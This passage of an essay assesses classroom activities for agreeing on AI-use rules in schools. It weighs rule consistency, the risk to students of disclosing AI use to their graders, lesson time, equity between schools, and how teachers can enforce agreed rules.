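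Mapping AI rules separately for each assignment also makes them harder to keep track of. Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 wanted explicit and *consistent* rules about AI, according to the Bok Center's *AI Literacy & Ethics*. If a high school student's six teachers each ran Align on the Line for four assignments a year, she would have 24 maps to remember and could easily break a rule by accident. A short school policy for the obvious cases, with class discussion for the rest, would probably serve her better than either alone.

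### Talking to the person who grades you

A student who speaks frankly about AI in class is speaking to the person who grades her and can report her. Teachers have to both help students learn and enforce the rules.

The Center has partly anticipated this. Scout the Field has an anonymous version in which students type their answers into a shared online board, and Align on the Line is limited to what someone could do. Watch the Replay is riskier because students map real experiences, and in one variation they post their maps on the wall. Students who don't use AI may map a story they have heard, which also gives other students a way to avoid describing their own use. If a student's choice broke a rule, the Center wants the teacher to acknowledge that honestly and focus on better choices in future. It doesn't suggest promising an amnesty, and without one, students need a good deal of courage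 to describe what they did.

Students are right to be cautious about disclosing AI use. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who didn't mention it. In one experiment, students judged a professor who admitted grading with AI, so the finding applies to teachers too. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Suppose a student loses one unit of a teacher's trust by disclosing and two by getting caught. Hiding AI use then loses less trust on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%, and the experienced teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment caught only 38% of ChatGPT essays.

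The best argument for agreeing on rules first is that Ana loses little by admitting to something her class has already called Totally Fine. Talking doesn't make it any safer to admit to uses the class has forbidden.

### Class time

If each play takes one lesson, all five take up about 3% of a 180-lesson course. That is manageable, particularly since, as Brookings points out, detecting cheating also takes time away from teaching.

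If all six of a student's teachers ran all five plays, she would sit through 30 lessons and sort her values six times, with less sincerity each time. Schools would do better to run most of the plays once, in homeroom or an advisory period, and leave only Align on the Line to subject teachers.

Some schools are also more likely than others to find time for these conversations. In CoSN's *Beyond CheatBots*, researchers who had studied how teachers and students define cheating worried that poorer schools would rely on bans and punishments while richer ones trained their staff and taught students to use AI well. Free handouts help a little, but a teacher with 35 students and a state test in May may not get round to using them.

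### Enforcing what the class agreed

Ms. Pratt's class has agreed that nobody will let a chatbot write the essay. Some students may do it anyway, and she is no better at spotting them than before. People may be more willing to follow a rule they helped make, but nobody has measured whether this is true of these students.

Supporters of enforcement could go further and argue that the plays might encourage cheating. The Center for Digital Thriving's *Educators and Youth Need AI Agency to Thrive* says that the project aims to destigmatize AI. Shame is unpleasant, but it presumably discourages some cheating. A student who learns from a wall of sticky notes that half the class secretly uses chatbots might feel less alone, or she might feel foolish for doing the work herself. Students are more likely to cheat when they believe everyone else does, so a teacher running Scout the Field should be ready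 for both reactions.

Illingworth responds to the problem of enforcement by treating trusting students and keeping assessment fair as separate jobs. A teacher can trust a class to make good decisions and still set work that a chatbot can't complete, so that honest students don't lose out. This is sensible, but Illingworth is conceding that trust isn't enough, and leaving the hardest part to the people who want to change assessment. Ms. Pratt didn't rely on trust alone either, since she had everyone write their outlines in class.

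A teacher who suspects a student can at least talk to them before imposing a penalty. At a school that Education Week reported on in 2025, teachers who suspect AI plagiarism talk to the student about appropriate uses and may let them redo the work. "It's not just about giving a zero and moving on," said Rubin, an educator there. The ASCD writer who came under suspicion for writing too well also wants teachers to ask first, but says that knowing a student doesn't mean ignoring evidence or excusing dishonesty.

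An innocent student who gets a chance to redo the work still loses a weekend, but that is much better than getting a zero. For a guilty student, the penalty may be too light. If the worst that can happen is having to write the essay after all, a student who has a chatbot write every essay saves time whenever a teacher misses one. A school could address this by offering the second chance only once and saying so in advance.
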